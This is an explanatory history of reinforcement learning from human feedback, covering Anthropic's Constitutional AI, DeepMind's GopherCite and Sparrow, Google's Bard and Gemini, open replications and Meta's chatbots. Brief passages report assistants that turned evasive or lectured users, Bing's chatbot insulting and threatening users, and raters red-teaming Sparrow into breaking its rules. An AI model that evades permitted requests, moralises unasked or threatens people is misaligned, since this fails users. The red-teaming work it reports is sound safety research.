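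Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistants less harmful than those trained on human harmlessness labels, and Bai and colleagues report that the new assistants were almost never evasive. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method because Anthropic had told the workers to prefer an explanation to an evasion when both were equally harmless, while the older models had learned from data that probably rewarded evasion. Too much training also made assistants lecture users or add stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

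The December experiments bear on the April claim about essential steps. For the ordinary RLHF models in this paper, Anthropic dropped context distillation, which had brought little benefit, and started reinforcement learning directly from base models. But the constitutional models went through supervised fine-tuning, then a preference model, then reinforcement learning, the same order as InstructGPT. Anthropic fine-tuned them first because a model that already gives roughly the right kind of answer needs less trial and error in reinforcement learning. The main difference from OpenAI's first stage was that a model wrote the demonstrations.

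Anthropic released Claude, its first public assistant, in March 2023. In the announcement, Anthropic linked it to the company's research on helpful, honest and harmless systems, but didn't give the model's size or the amount of human feedback used to train it. In May 2023 Anthropic confirmed that it had used Constitutional AI and published Claude's principles. Some drew on the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and others on DeepMind's rules for its assistant Sparrow.

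## How close was DeepMind's Sparrow to the OpenAI recipe?

Sparrow was a conversational assistant from DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. It answered questions and could search Google for evidence. In September 2022, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* how they trained it with supervised fine-tuning, reward models and reinforcement learning, in the same order as InstructGPT. Anthropic drew on Sparrow's rules for Claude.

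Sparrow's training followed the same order of stages as InstructGPT's but differed considerably within them. In the supervised stage, DeepMind used answers written by a model and approved by people. It added a reward model that checked the assistant against 23 written rules, and used A2C instead of PPO. Sparrow also produced eight candidate answers to each message and showed the user only the best. DeepMind had tried most of these ideas by March 2022, when the InstructGPT paper came out, so Sparrow was not a modified copy of InstructGPT.

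### DeepMind's own route

DeepMind researchers co-wrote the 2017 paper on learning from human comparisons, and people later moved both ways between DeepMind and OpenAI. Jan Leike left DeepMind for OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, who was listed last on OpenAI's 2019 paper, was at DeepMind by March 2022 and became one of Sparrow's three supervisors.

That month Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) presented GopherCite in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. GopherCite is a version of Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model, that answers a question and quotes a web page in support. The researchers say they followed the 2017 paper and OpenAI's papers of 2019 and 2020.

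For the supervised stage, the researchers prompted Gopher with a few examples and had it write tens of thousands of answers with quotations. Contractors judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it, and about 5,000 good ones became the first training set. Fine-tuning lasted only 60 steps because its main purpose was to teach the quotation format. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 33,242 pairs of answers and used it to train Gopher with A2C and a KL penalty. They repeated the whole cycle several times.

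They tested GopherCite on factual questions from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries, and on requests for explanations from ELI5, a Reddit forum. These are the percentages of answers that raters found both plausible and supported:

| Model | Answer shown | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | first | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | first | 60.9 | 46.3 |
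| SFT | best of 64 | 80.0 | 57.9 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | best of 64 (Natural Questions) or 16 (ELI5) | 74.8 | 66.9 |

Reinforcement learning raised the score of the model's first answer by about 10 points. Reranking, which here meant drawing 64 answers from the supervised model and keeping the one with the highest reward score, added 30 points on Natural Questions and 21 on ELI5. When combined with reranking, reinforcement learning helped on one set of questions and not on the other, but neither difference is firm because the test sets had only 115 and 121 questions, with margins of error of about 6 to 8 points. The reward model was clearly useful even without reinforcement learning, and DeepMind kept reranking for Sparrow.

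### Preferences and rules

Sparrow started from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers prompted it with a conversation written by hand, in which a polite assistant admits to being a computer program and tells a user with a tingling leg to ask a doctor. Unlike Anthropic's prompt, the conversation included examples of the assistant declining to answer to avoid harm. With this prompt, Chinchilla produced the first answers for people to judge, and it later served as the baseline.

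In the preference task, raters read an unfinished conversation and chose the best of several continuations, usually two with search evidence and two without. Their choices therefore also indicated when to search. A model wrote the user's lines as well as the assistant's, whereas Anthropic's workers wrote their own messages. DeepMind collected about 50,000 of these comparisons and added 23,412 from GopherCite.

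The other task was adversarial probing. DeepMind showed a participant one rule, asked them to steer the conversation so that Sparrow would break it, and then asked whether it had. This produced 14,576 conversations. The rules were meant to make Sparrow helpful, correct and harmless. Some concerned ordinary quality, such as staying on topic and avoiding repetition. Others barred threats, insults, stereotypes, conspiracy theories, and medical, legal or financial advice. To keep Sparrow from passing as a person, four rules barred it from claiming a body, a human life history, or feelings and opinions, and from building a relationship with the user.

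Glaese and colleagues also tested whether specific rules were better than a general instruction to avoid harm. Participants held 1,078 conversations with the prompted model, half aimed at a particular rule and half at harm in general. Other raters judged every conversation against all the rules. Agreement between raters was 0.53 when they were asked about specific harms and 0.37 when they were asked about harm in general, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

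Specific rules also let DeepMind get more out of its data. From the conversations aimed at particular rules, the researchers trained one classifier that took a rule as input and another that simply labelled conversations safe or unsafe. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that didn't, the first classifier ranked them correctly 85% of the time and the second 77%. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%. Needing less data matters because it comes from people trying to provoke offensive text, and DeepMind limited how much of that text they had to see. The general instruction was still useful because at least 19 of 566 conversations that targeted it revealed harms outside the specific rules.

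### Two kinds of reward model

Sparrow's preference reward model gives each candidate answer a score s. The probability that a person picks answer b from a set is

$$P(b) = \frac{e^{s_b}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

With only two answers, this equals σ(s_b − s_o), the formula in InstructGPT's reward loss, where s_o is the other answer's score. DeepMind's main addition was to include a distractor, a random answer from another conversation, in each comparison. This trained the model to give low scores to fluent but irrelevant answers.

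The rule reward model instead takes as input a conversation, the text of one rule, and a question asking whether Sparrow followed the rule. Its score is the probability it assigns to "Yes". One model covers all 23 rules because the rule is part of the input. OpenAI and Anthropic had each used a single score for everything they wanted. With a separate score for each rule, a developer can reweight the rules without collecting new judgements.

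### From supervised fine-tuning to self-play

DeepMind fine-tuned Chinchilla on the answers raters had preferred, and on Sparrow's replies in probing conversations that raters judged good and free of rule violations. OpenAI had paid people to write better answers than GPT-3's, but DeepMind's raters could only choose among answers its models had produced.

The overview in Sparrow's paper describes reinforcement learning as starting from the prompted base model. According to the paper's detailed account of the training, the researchers tried starting from both that model and a fine-tuned one, and the final Sparrow began from the fine-tuned model, as InstructGPT had.

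In reinforcement learning, Sparrow wrote one message at a time and received a reward at the end of it. The conversations began with ELI5 questions, with excerpts from human conversations, or with hostile questions that a prompted Chinchilla had generated. Sparrow then continued them by playing both sides, and each acceptable message became part of the context for a later one, up to 12 messages. Anthropic had instead trained on single replies to conversations it had already collected. The reward for one of Sparrow's answers was

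$$R = R_{pref} + \frac{1}{23}\sum_{i=1}^{23} R_{rule_i} - \beta T - \gamma I$$

R_pref is the preference reward and R_rule is the reward for following a rule, both rescaled to comparable ranges. T is the number of tokens in the answer, so the small constant β discourages long answers. I is 1 if the answer breaks the required format and 0 otherwise, and γ sets a large penalty for breaking it. When Sparrow played the user, only the preference reward counted.

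To train on this reward, A2C uses a second network, the value function, to predict at each token the reward that the finished answer will receive. If it predicts 0.3 and the answer earns 0.8, the difference, called the advantage, is 0.5, and training makes the chosen tokens more likely. If the answer earns 0.1, the advantage is −0.2, and training makes them less likely. PPO also uses the advantage, but limits how far an update can change each token's probability. DeepMind relied on a KL penalty, which also kept Sparrow from settling on one high-scoring answer.

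Glaese and colleagues also tried V-MPO, a more complex reinforcement learning algorithm, but it needed more computation and didn't significantly improve performance. They don't report a comparison with PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used, so it is unclear whether PPO would have produced a better Sparrow. A2C was convenient because GopherCite had used it.

To save memory, the researchers trained only the top 16 of Chinchilla's 80 layers. Reinforcement learning needed five models at once: the one in training, the fixed reference model for the KL penalty, and three reward models (two for preferences and one for rules). Five complete copies would have had 350 billion parameters, but sharing the lower 64 layers reduced the total to about 126 billion. Sharing layers also saved memory during reranking.

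### Choosing among eight answers

For each user message, Sparrow writes four answers without searching. It also writes two search queries, takes two results from each, and writes an answer based on each result. The reward models then score all eight answers with the formula

$$R_{rerank} = \sigma\left(R_{pref} - \bar{R}_{pref}\right) \times \left(\prod_{i=1}^{23} R_{rule_i}\right)^{1/23}$$

Here R̄_pref is the average preference score on the validation data, and R_rule is the estimated probability that the answer follows a rule. Suppose an answer scores 1 point above the average and has a 95% chance of following each rule. Its combined score is 0.73 × 0.95 = 0.69. A rival scores 1.5 points above the average but has only a 1% chance of following one of the rules, which lowers the rule factor from 0.95 to 0.78. Its combined score is 0.82 × 0.78 = 0.64, so Sparrow shows the first answer.

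If raters would like the rival answer even more, at 2.5 points above the average, its score rises to 0.72 and it wins despite almost certainly breaking a rule. The rules therefore strongly influence which answer is chosen but don't automatically exclude answers that break them.

### Rule-breaking and evidence

DeepMind's participants got the final Sparrow to break the rule they were targeting in 8% of adversarial conversations. The prompted model broke rules about three times as often, according to a DeepMind post that SiliconANGLE (2022) quoted. The participants chose their own line of attack and judged whether it had worked, so the 8% figure measures how well Sparrow resisted paid raters working through a list of 18 rules. A more skilled attacker might have succeeded more often.

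The average also hides large differences between rules. Training did not help Sparrow follow the rules on stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, or medical and legal advice. The researchers suspected three causes. Sparrow often found web pages that seemed to support a medical answer or a stereotype. To protect the raters, the researchers had collected less data on these rules. And many of the people who chose the preferred answers had never seen the rules, so they may have rewarded answers that broke them.

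To measure helpfulness, raters compared each model's answer with those of two prompted Chinchillas, one that always searched and one that never did. The conversations opened with 200 test messages, half from ELI5 and half from people asked to put factual questions to Sparrow. A model no better than the other two would win a third of the time. The version that used reinforcement learning with reranking won most often and was also the most resistant to attempts to make it break rules. In a separate experiment without search or reranking, training on preferences alone led raters to prefer the model's answers more often but increased rule-breaking. Adding the rule rewards and hostile questions to the training reduced rule-breaking. Anthropic had found the same conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness.

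When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, raters judged the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time. It gave evidence on 84% of the turns where raters thought it necessary, so it gave a supported answer on about 66% of those turns (0.78 × 0.84). The prompted model, when free to decide whether to search, gave evidence on 70% of these turns, and raters judged 70% of its answers with evidence plausible and supported, which comes to 49%. Much of the improvement therefore came from searching at the right times.

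A supported answer can still be false if the web page is wrong, so Glaese and colleagues themselves fact-checked 100 ordinary conversations with Sparrow. About 80% of its answers were true or mostly true, and 63% were fully true, compared with 44% for the prompted model without search. They add that a user who tries to make Sparrow give a false answer can easily do so.

On ELI5 questions, raters preferred Sparrow to GopherCite 63% of the time, although Sparrow had a quarter as many parameters and chose among 4 answers instead of 16. DeepMind also found almost no alignment tax on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge. This result is closer to Anthropic's than to OpenAI's, though MMLU doesn't test the skills that had declined most in OpenAI's models.

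### Biases that remained or grew

Each of Sparrow's rules concerns a single conversation, so a model can follow all of them even if its answers as a whole lean towards a stereotype. To test for this, DeepMind used sentences such as "The mechanic told the customer she had fixed the car" and asked who "she" was. A score of 1 means every answer reinforces a stereotype, −1 means every answer goes against one, and 0 means the two balance.

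On Winogender, a set of such sentences, reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.06 to 0.10. On the harder part of Winobias, a similar set, the prompted and trained models were both about 36 percentage points more accurate when the right answer matched the stereotype.

The clearest increase in bias came on BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups, some of which leave out the information needed to answer. On those questions, the average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, with increases in 10 of 11 categories, and accuracy fell from 87% to 65%. The trained model said "I don't know" less often, and its guesses tended to follow the stereotype. The results suggest that rewarding an assistant for answering can make its biases more visible. They don't show what an ordinary user would have seen, because DeepMind had to give the models five solved examples first. Without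 them, the prompted model declined every question.

### What DeepMind credited, and how LaMDA differed

Glaese and colleagues credit Anthropic with the aims "helpful, honest and harmless", but replaced "honest" with "correct" because their methods don't train honesty directly. They compare their reinforcement learning with Anthropic's, which they say they extended with self-play, search, detailed rules and automatically generated hostile questions. They took the form of the preference model from OpenAI's 2019 work, and the cycle of collecting judgements on improved models from its 2020 work. They cite InstructGPT for a similar cycle of evaluation and training, and compare Sparrow with it on the alignment tax and disagreement among raters, but no part of Sparrow's design depends on it.

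*LaMDA*, published in January 2022, describes a Google language model for dialogue. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) reports that the model's answers were labelled for whether they were sensible, specific and interesting, whether they broke a safety policy, and how far outside knowledge supported them. Sparrow's rules resemble LaMDA's safety objectives, and both systems choose among several candidate answers, but LaMDA's developers used no reinforcement learning.

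| | InstructGPT | Sparrow | LaMDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | answers written by contractors | model answers approved by raters | human demonstrations and labelled dialogues |
| Human judgements | rankings of answers | choice of the best answer; verdict on each rule | ratings of individual answers |
| Reinforcement learning | PPO | A2C | none |
| Ranking of candidates in use | no | yes | yes |
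| Web search | no | yes | yes |

LaMDA's raters graded each answer on its own instead of choosing between answers. Google collected labels for individual safety rules but, unlike DeepMind, did not use them separately to reduce violations. Menick and colleagues call LaMDA "fully supervised". Alphabet therefore had two methods for training assistants in early 2022, and only DeepMind's used RLHF.

### When Google adopted RLHF

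Sparrow apparently never had a public release. DeepMind (2022) introduced it as a research model and proof of concept, and Irving considered it unready for deployment, according to VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*. DeepMind did publish the transcripts it had checked for accuracy.

Google released Bard, later renamed Gemini, to the public in March 2023. Bard first ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, as Google had announced in *An important next step on our AI journey*. At the launch, Google wrote in *Try Bard and share your feedback* that the next critical step in improving Bard was to get feedback from more people. This is weak evidence that Google used RLHF, since a company can use feedback in many other ways.

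Google had also asked employees to rewrite Bard's poor answers, 9to5Google reported. It told them to avoid stereotypes and not to imply that Bard had emotions or human experiences. If an answer gave medical, legal or financial advice, they were to mark it down instead of rewriting it. Sparrow's rules address the same subjects, but Google didn't necessarily take the instructions from DeepMind, because LaMDA already had similar safety objectives. The rewritten answers could have served as demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, though the report doesn't establish that Google used them that way.

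Later in 2023, Bard was running on PaLM 2, which had replaced LaMDA. In an announcement that TechCity reproduced, Google said it had applied reinforcement learning using feedback such as users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The earliest dated document to name RLHF in connection with Bard appears to be the 19 October 2023 version of *An overview of Bard* (Manyika and Hsiao, 2023). Google revised that document periodically, so the company may have used RLHF and said so some months earlier.

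The evidence is much better for Gemini 1.0, the model family Google announced in December 2023. *Gemini* (2023) describes supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF with a reward model. A later revision of the report gives more detail. Google collects prompts, fine-tunes on answers written by experts or models, trains a reward model on human feedback, and then runs reinforcement learning, improving the reward model as it goes. The report cites Ouyang and colleagues, among others, for the supervised stage, and Bai and colleagues for RLHF. It doesn't name the reinforcement learning algorithm where it describes these stages, so we can't tell from it whether Google used A2C, PPO or something else. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) still lists supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling and reinforcement learning, with more computation for reinforcement learning and more use of rewards that a program can verify.

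## How did the recipe spread after ChatGPT?

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free website on 30 November 2022. Anthropic and DeepMind had already trained assistants with RLHF, but neither had opened one to the public. ChatGPT's popularity showed how much such an assistant could be worth, and within six months companies, universities and volunteers were building their own. They worked from published papers, public data and free code, and some bought human feedback from OpenAI's suppliers. Many never trained a reward model or ran PPO, because they could get a passable assistant far more cheaply by fine-tuning on answers from OpenAI's models.

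### What OpenAI disclosed about ChatGPT

OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT's training in a few paragraphs of its launch announcement and never published a full paper on it. The company said it had used InstructGPT's methods with slight differences in data collection. For the supervised stage, trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and they could consult suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with InstructGPT's data, which it had converted into dialogue.

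The comparisons came from conversations that trainers held with the chatbot. OpenAI picked chatbot messages at random, sampled several alternatives to each, and had trainers rank them. It trained reward models on the rankings, used them to fine-tune the chatbot with PPO, and repeated the process several times. OpenAI started with a GPT-3.5 model, a successor to GPT-3 that had finished training in early 2022.

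OpenAI trained ChatGPT on conversational data and with repeated rounds of feedback, which brought it closer to Anthropic's April 2022 method than InstructGPT had been, although OpenAI didn't credit Anthropic with either. OpenAI also tried to train the model to refuse inappropriate requests, a problem it had postponed with InstructGPT. It gave no figures for the number of trainers, conversations or parameters, so rivals who wanted numbers to work from still had to use the InstructGPT paper.

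Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, and they couldn't recall a consumer internet service that had grown faster. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI that month. In February it added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, and Google announced Bard the same week. A company that already owned a large base model could expect the extra training to take little computation, since InstructGPT's PPO stage had needed very little compared with GPT-3's original training.

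### Which OpenAI models used PPO

OpenAI did not use RLHF for every model it sold under the "Instruct" name, though outsiders often assumed it had. Much of the confusion goes back to *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, OpenAI's January 2022 announcement that InstructGPT models had become the default for its customers. OpenAI described RLHF with PPO there and added in a footnote that the customers' models came from a "similar but slightly different training method".

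In late November 2022, OpenAI named that method, FeedME, in an index of its models for researchers. FeedME consisted of supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model-written answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7.

| Model | Base series | Training |
|---|---|---|
| davinci-instruct-beta | GPT-3 | SFT on human demonstrations |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | FeedME |
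| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | PPO against a reward model |
| ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 | SFT on dialogues, reward model, PPO |

FeedME uses human judgements of a model's answers but no reinforcement learning. Jan Leike said that the highly rated answers used for training came from a mix of previously trained models. If some of those models had gone through PPO, text-davinci-002 could have picked up habits from RLHF by imitating their answers. One outside researcher mistakenly attributed text-davinci-002's odd behaviour to RLHF and discussed it with dozens of people over months, and nobody corrected the mistake.

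Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, which was trained with PPO, gives a rough idea of what PPO added, since both models belong to the GPT-3.5 series. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* compared them in the week text-davinci-003 was released. The newer model was over 30% more accurate at classifying 250 Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops as positive, negative or neutral when the prompt contained no examples. With four examples, it was slightly less accurate than the older model, at 87.2% against 91.6%. It was much better at rhyme and metre, and its one-sentence summaries were longer, averaging 42 words compared with 23.

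Scale was not neutral, because it had supplied OpenAI with the human feedback and ran the test on its own product. But the results fit Leike's remark in The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* that people rated text-davinci-003 higher even though it was not fundamentally more capable. Most of the gain appeared on prompts without examples, the kind of request InstructGPT's developers had set out to improve.

### Papers, data, code and contractors

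The papers of 2017 to 2022 gave other developers the loss functions and the order of the stages. For example, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023), a July report from Fudan University and ByteDance, takes its reward loss from OpenAI's 2020 summarisation paper. It adds a second term, from Anthropic's 2021 paper, that also trains the reward model to predict the text of the preferred answer.

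Developers could avoid the cost of hiring labellers by using public datasets of human comparisons. The most widely used were OpenAI's summary comparisons of 2020 and Anthropic's dialogue comparisons of 2022. Their weakness is that people had judged the output of older models, which a newer assistant's answers may not resemble. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of unfamiliar summaries on reward models trained on OpenAI's comparisons. The reward models were less accurate on the validation comparisons, which covered 241 different pairings of summary sources, than on the training comparisons, which covered 47.

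The recipe then spread through free software. Leandro von Werra and colleagues began the TRL library in 2020 as a PPO trainer modelled on OpenAI's 2019 work. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, expanded it after ChatGPT. CarperAI, an open research group, wrote trlX for larger models. HPC-AI Tech, a company that makes software for training on many processors, released ColossalChat, and Microsoft released DeepSpeed-Chat.

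| Code | Notable release | What it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| TRL | April 2023 | all three stages on a 7B model, with votes on Stack Exchange answers as the preferences |
| trlX | early 2023 | OpenAI's 2020 summarisation experiment |
| ColossalChat | March 2023 | all three stages, with English and Chinese training data |
| DeepSpeed-Chat | April 2023 | all three stages, with InstructGPT's optional pretraining term |

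Microsoft advertised that DeepSpeed-Chat could take a 13B model through the pipeline in about nine hours on eight processors, for under $300 of rented computing. The price excluded the cost of collecting demonstrations and comparisons, which had been the expensive part for OpenAI.

OpenAssistant, a project organised by the German non-profit LAION, collected its training data from unpaid volunteers. The dataset, released in April 2023, contained 161,443 messages in 35 languages from more than 13,500 contributors. Like ChatGPT's trainers, the volunteers wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages. They also ranked competing replies to the same message, so developers could use the data for supervised fine-tuning and to train a reward model.

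Contractors were another link between developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had both recruited labellers through Upwork. In October 2022 CarperAI named Scale, which was also supplying feedback to OpenAI, as a partner in its plan for an open instruction-following model. By 25 January 2023 Scale was offering readers a guide to fine-tuning such models themselves, according to its *Company Updates & Technology Articles*. A developer that hired an experienced supplier got workers and software already set up for ranking answers, but it didn't get another customer's rankings and still had to decide what its labellers should prefer.

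### Why the papers were not enough

A team with the papers, the data and the code could still fail at the last stage, reinforcement learning with PPO. Zheng and colleagues describe repeated failed runs as normal. PPO uses four models (the assistant, reference, reward and value models), and a fault in any of them can ruin the run. Because the reward can rise while the answers get worse, they recommend also tracking the length of the answers, the KL divergence from the supervised model, and perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token.

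"Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I: PPO" introduced PPO-max, a version of the algorithm with tighter limits on how much the assistant can change during training. The team released the code and its reward models, and reported from its own comparison that its 7B and 13B assistants were comparable to ChatGPT in alignment. The code was probably the more useful contribution, because the lack of open implementations had been a serious obstacle for researchers.

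Huang and colleagues documented the missing instructions while reproducing the 2020 summarisation paper. They considered InstructGPT too hard to reproduce because its tasks are difficult to grade and each training run takes a long time. They listed more than 20 details that affect the result, several of them small enough that an author could easily leave them out.

Developers train models on batches of texts of unequal length and fill out the short ones with a padding token, which the training loss ignores. Many used the end-of-text token as padding. The loss then also ignored the token marking the real end of each summary, so the trained model often didn't learn to stop writing.

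Another concerns dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. PPO divides each token's probability under the updated model by its probability under the model that wrote the answer. Before the first update these are the same model, so the ratio should be exactly 1. With dropout on, the same token might get a probability of 0.20 on one pass and 0.25 on the next. The ratio is then 1.25, above PPO's usual limit of 1.2, even though the model has not been updated. The random differences also distort the KL penalty.

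Developers also have to read the reward at the right token. A reward model can output a number at every token, but only the number at the end-of-text token is the score. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the output was −4.87 at the first token of a summary and 0.65 at the end-of-text token. Code that read the wrong position would have trained the language model on a meaningless number.

The 2020 paper gives the spread of the reward model's initial weights as 1/(d+1), where d is the width of the network, while OpenAI's code uses 1/√(d+1). Huang and colleagues call this a typo. The two formulas agree if the first is a variance and the second a standard deviation, but a reader who took the paper's figure as a standard deviation would start with weights 45 times too small in a network 2,048 units wide. Zheng and colleagues mistakenly omit the minus sign when they first print the reward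 loss, which would teach the model to prefer the worse answer, but they restore it in their next equation.

With these details settled, Huang and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters from four random starting points each, using one learning rate for all three stages. Larger models wrote better summaries, and the two largest beat the 1.3B model that OpenAI had released. GPT-3.5, rather than people, judged the summaries, which makes the result somewhat less certain. Huang and colleagues describe their work as the first open reproduction of how the 2020 results improve with model size. It appeared in March 2024, three and a half years after the original, even though OpenAI had published code and data.

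### Copying the answers instead

Imitation training avoids all of this by fine-tuning a base model on answers collected from another company's assistant. The method became popular in March 2023, a few weeks after Meta gave researchers access to LLaMA, a family of base models good enough to be worth tuning.

Researchers at Stanford University announced Alpaca on 13 March. They started from 175 tasks written by people and had text-davinci-003 invent similar ones and answer them. Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives* lists the resulting dataset at 52,000 entries. The Stanford team put the cost of generating them at under $500. Fine-tuning the 7B LLaMA model took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100. Stanford limited Alpaca to academic use, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade customers to build competing models from its outputs.

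A group based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, released Vicuna on 30 March. They made it by fine-tuning LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. Because real people had written the requests, the data covered users' needs better than Alpaca's invented tasks did. Training the 13B version cost about $300. The group reported that the model reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality when judged by GPT-4, but warned that the test was not rigorous.

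Alpaca was trained on answers from text-davinci-003, and Vicuna on answers from ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained both source models with PPO, so its reward models had shaped those answers. But the developers of Alpaca and Vicuna didn't have a reward model to score new answers. To correct a recurring fault, they would have needed different examples or their own comparisons of answers.

OpenAI had also pointed out in its ChatGPT announcement that supervised training has a weakness. It teaches a model to copy answers based on what their writer knows, even though the best answer depends on what the model itself has learned. A small model trained to imitate a much larger model's confident answers may therefore learn to state things as fact without having the information to get them right.

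Zheng and colleagues observed in July 2023 that LLaMA had helped developers of open models quickly reach the supervised fine-tuning stage, but that the cost of failed runs discouraged them from going on to RLHF.

### Would rivals have adopted RLHF anyway?

In January 2023, Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper, set off an argument with *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023). He defended his earlier work against the charge that it had sped up dangerous AI development by making language models profitable. He wrote that RLHF had added little to profits so far, since imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed it once it became important.

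Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He called RLHF approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and credited it with most of ChatGPT's success. He argued that supervised training would have been more laborious and given OpenAI less control over offensive or controversial replies, the main problem with earlier chatbots. He also doubted that anyone else would have stepped in. He wrote that Anthropic was the only other lab focused on capabilities that had built an RLHF pipeline, and he didn't count it because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

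Christiano replied that ChatGPT also had a better base model than GPT-3, that OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to users, and that anyone could try it. In his view, the public hadn't noticed how far language models had come, so a good chatbot was bound to surprise people. He thought the effect would have been very similar with supervised training on good dialogues. He also thought John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good without him.

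The publication dates count against Habryka's claim about other laboratories. DeepMind presented GopherCite in March 2022, Anthropic published its RLHF paper in April, and DeepMind presented Sparrow in September, all before ChatGPT's release in November. Neither company needed a commercial success to persuade it that the method was worth building.

Habryka's doubt that other teams came to RLHF independently is harder to dismiss. He asked Christiano for examples of RLHF teams that didn't descend from Christiano's own work. DeepMind is a poor example because it contributed to the 2017 paper, and Geoffrey Irving, who worked on its Sparrow project, had previously started the OpenAI team that first applied the method to language models. The dates therefore show that RLHF would have spread without ChatGPT, but not that someone would have invented it without the 2017 paper.

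ChatGPT affected the timing of products. Claude and Bard both reached the public within four months of its release. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano at first found this unreasonable, but accepted it as plausible after Habryka explained that he was counting total AI spending of $200 billion to $500 billion a year.

OpenAI's own models give some support to Christiano's view of PPO's value. Text-davinci-003 was trained with PPO and came out two days before ChatGPT, but OpenAI sold it mainly as a tool for developers, and it reached a much smaller audience. RLHF was therefore not enough to produce ChatGPT's success. The evidence on whether it was necessary is weaker. InstructGPT outperformed its supervised-only counterpart, but it also had extra training data, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

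Later in the thread, Habryka cited Bing's chatbot, which had insulted and threatened users in February 2023, as evidence for his side. He thought it showed what a company gets without RLHF, but he was relying on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Others replied that text-davinci-002 and LaMDA, both trained without reinforcement learning, did not share some of its faults, so careless training could explain those faults equally well. One participant suggested that RLHF might improve a typical good answer only a little but do much more to prevent bad ones. If so, average preference scores would understate its value to a company worried about its reputation.

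Imitation models do not settle whether Christiano was right. Researchers at Stanford and the Toyota Research Institute reported in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) that supervised training on GPT-4's answers could produce a better model than training on GPT-3.5's answers followed by reinforcement learning with GPT-4 as the judge. Good enough demonstrations can thus make up for a missing reinforcement learning stage. But OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with RLHF, so its answers already reflected that training. Christiano's claim was about getting good enough dialogues without such a model, and OpenAI has never published a comparison between ChatGPT and a version trained only on its trainers' conversations.

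## What did Meta keep and change in Llama 2-Chat?

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2-Chat, an assistant built on Llama 2, the successor to its LLaMA base models. Developers could download the model and use it commercially, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not release the weights of ChatGPT, Claude and Bard.

Meta kept all three stages of the InstructGPT pipeline and named the papers it had drawn on. But it collected about four times as many comparisons as OpenAI had for InstructGPT, and it trained two reward models instead of one. It also used rejection sampling, a simpler way to train a model on a reward model's scores, until late in the project, when it began using PPO.

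### Meta's work without reinforcement learning

Meta released its previous chatbot, BlenderBot 3, in August 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers fine-tuned OPT-175B, an open Meta base model, on public collections of dialogues and questions. The chatbot could search the web, and a separate classifier blocked replies that looked unsafe. The researchers mixed pretraining tasks into the fine-tuning, much as OpenAI had done with InstructGPT, but they used supervised training instead of a reward model and PPO.

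Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and planned to retrain it on users' reactions. Its researchers tested several kinds of feedback on chatbots with 3 billion parameters to find out which was most useful. Human evaluators rated 33% of the replies from BlenderBot 2, the previous version, as good. Reranking its replies using good-or-bad labels raised this to 36%, and fine-tuning on people's corrected replies raised it to 40%. Corrections to the step that had failed, such as a poor search query, raised it to 42%. The best result, 47%, came from adding DIRECTOR, which attaches a classifier to the language model and steers it away from tokens likely to lead to a bad reply.

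*Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022), which describes these experiments in full, reports that DIRECTOR also did better than reward-based learning from good-or-bad labels. This gave Meta some evidence against training on rewards, though it came from small models and very simple labels. Meta was still improving BlenderBot through fine-tuning a month before it released Llama 2-Chat. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes BlenderBot 3x, which Meta fine-tuned on conversations with the public. People rated it above BlenderBot 3.

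### LIMA's thousand examples

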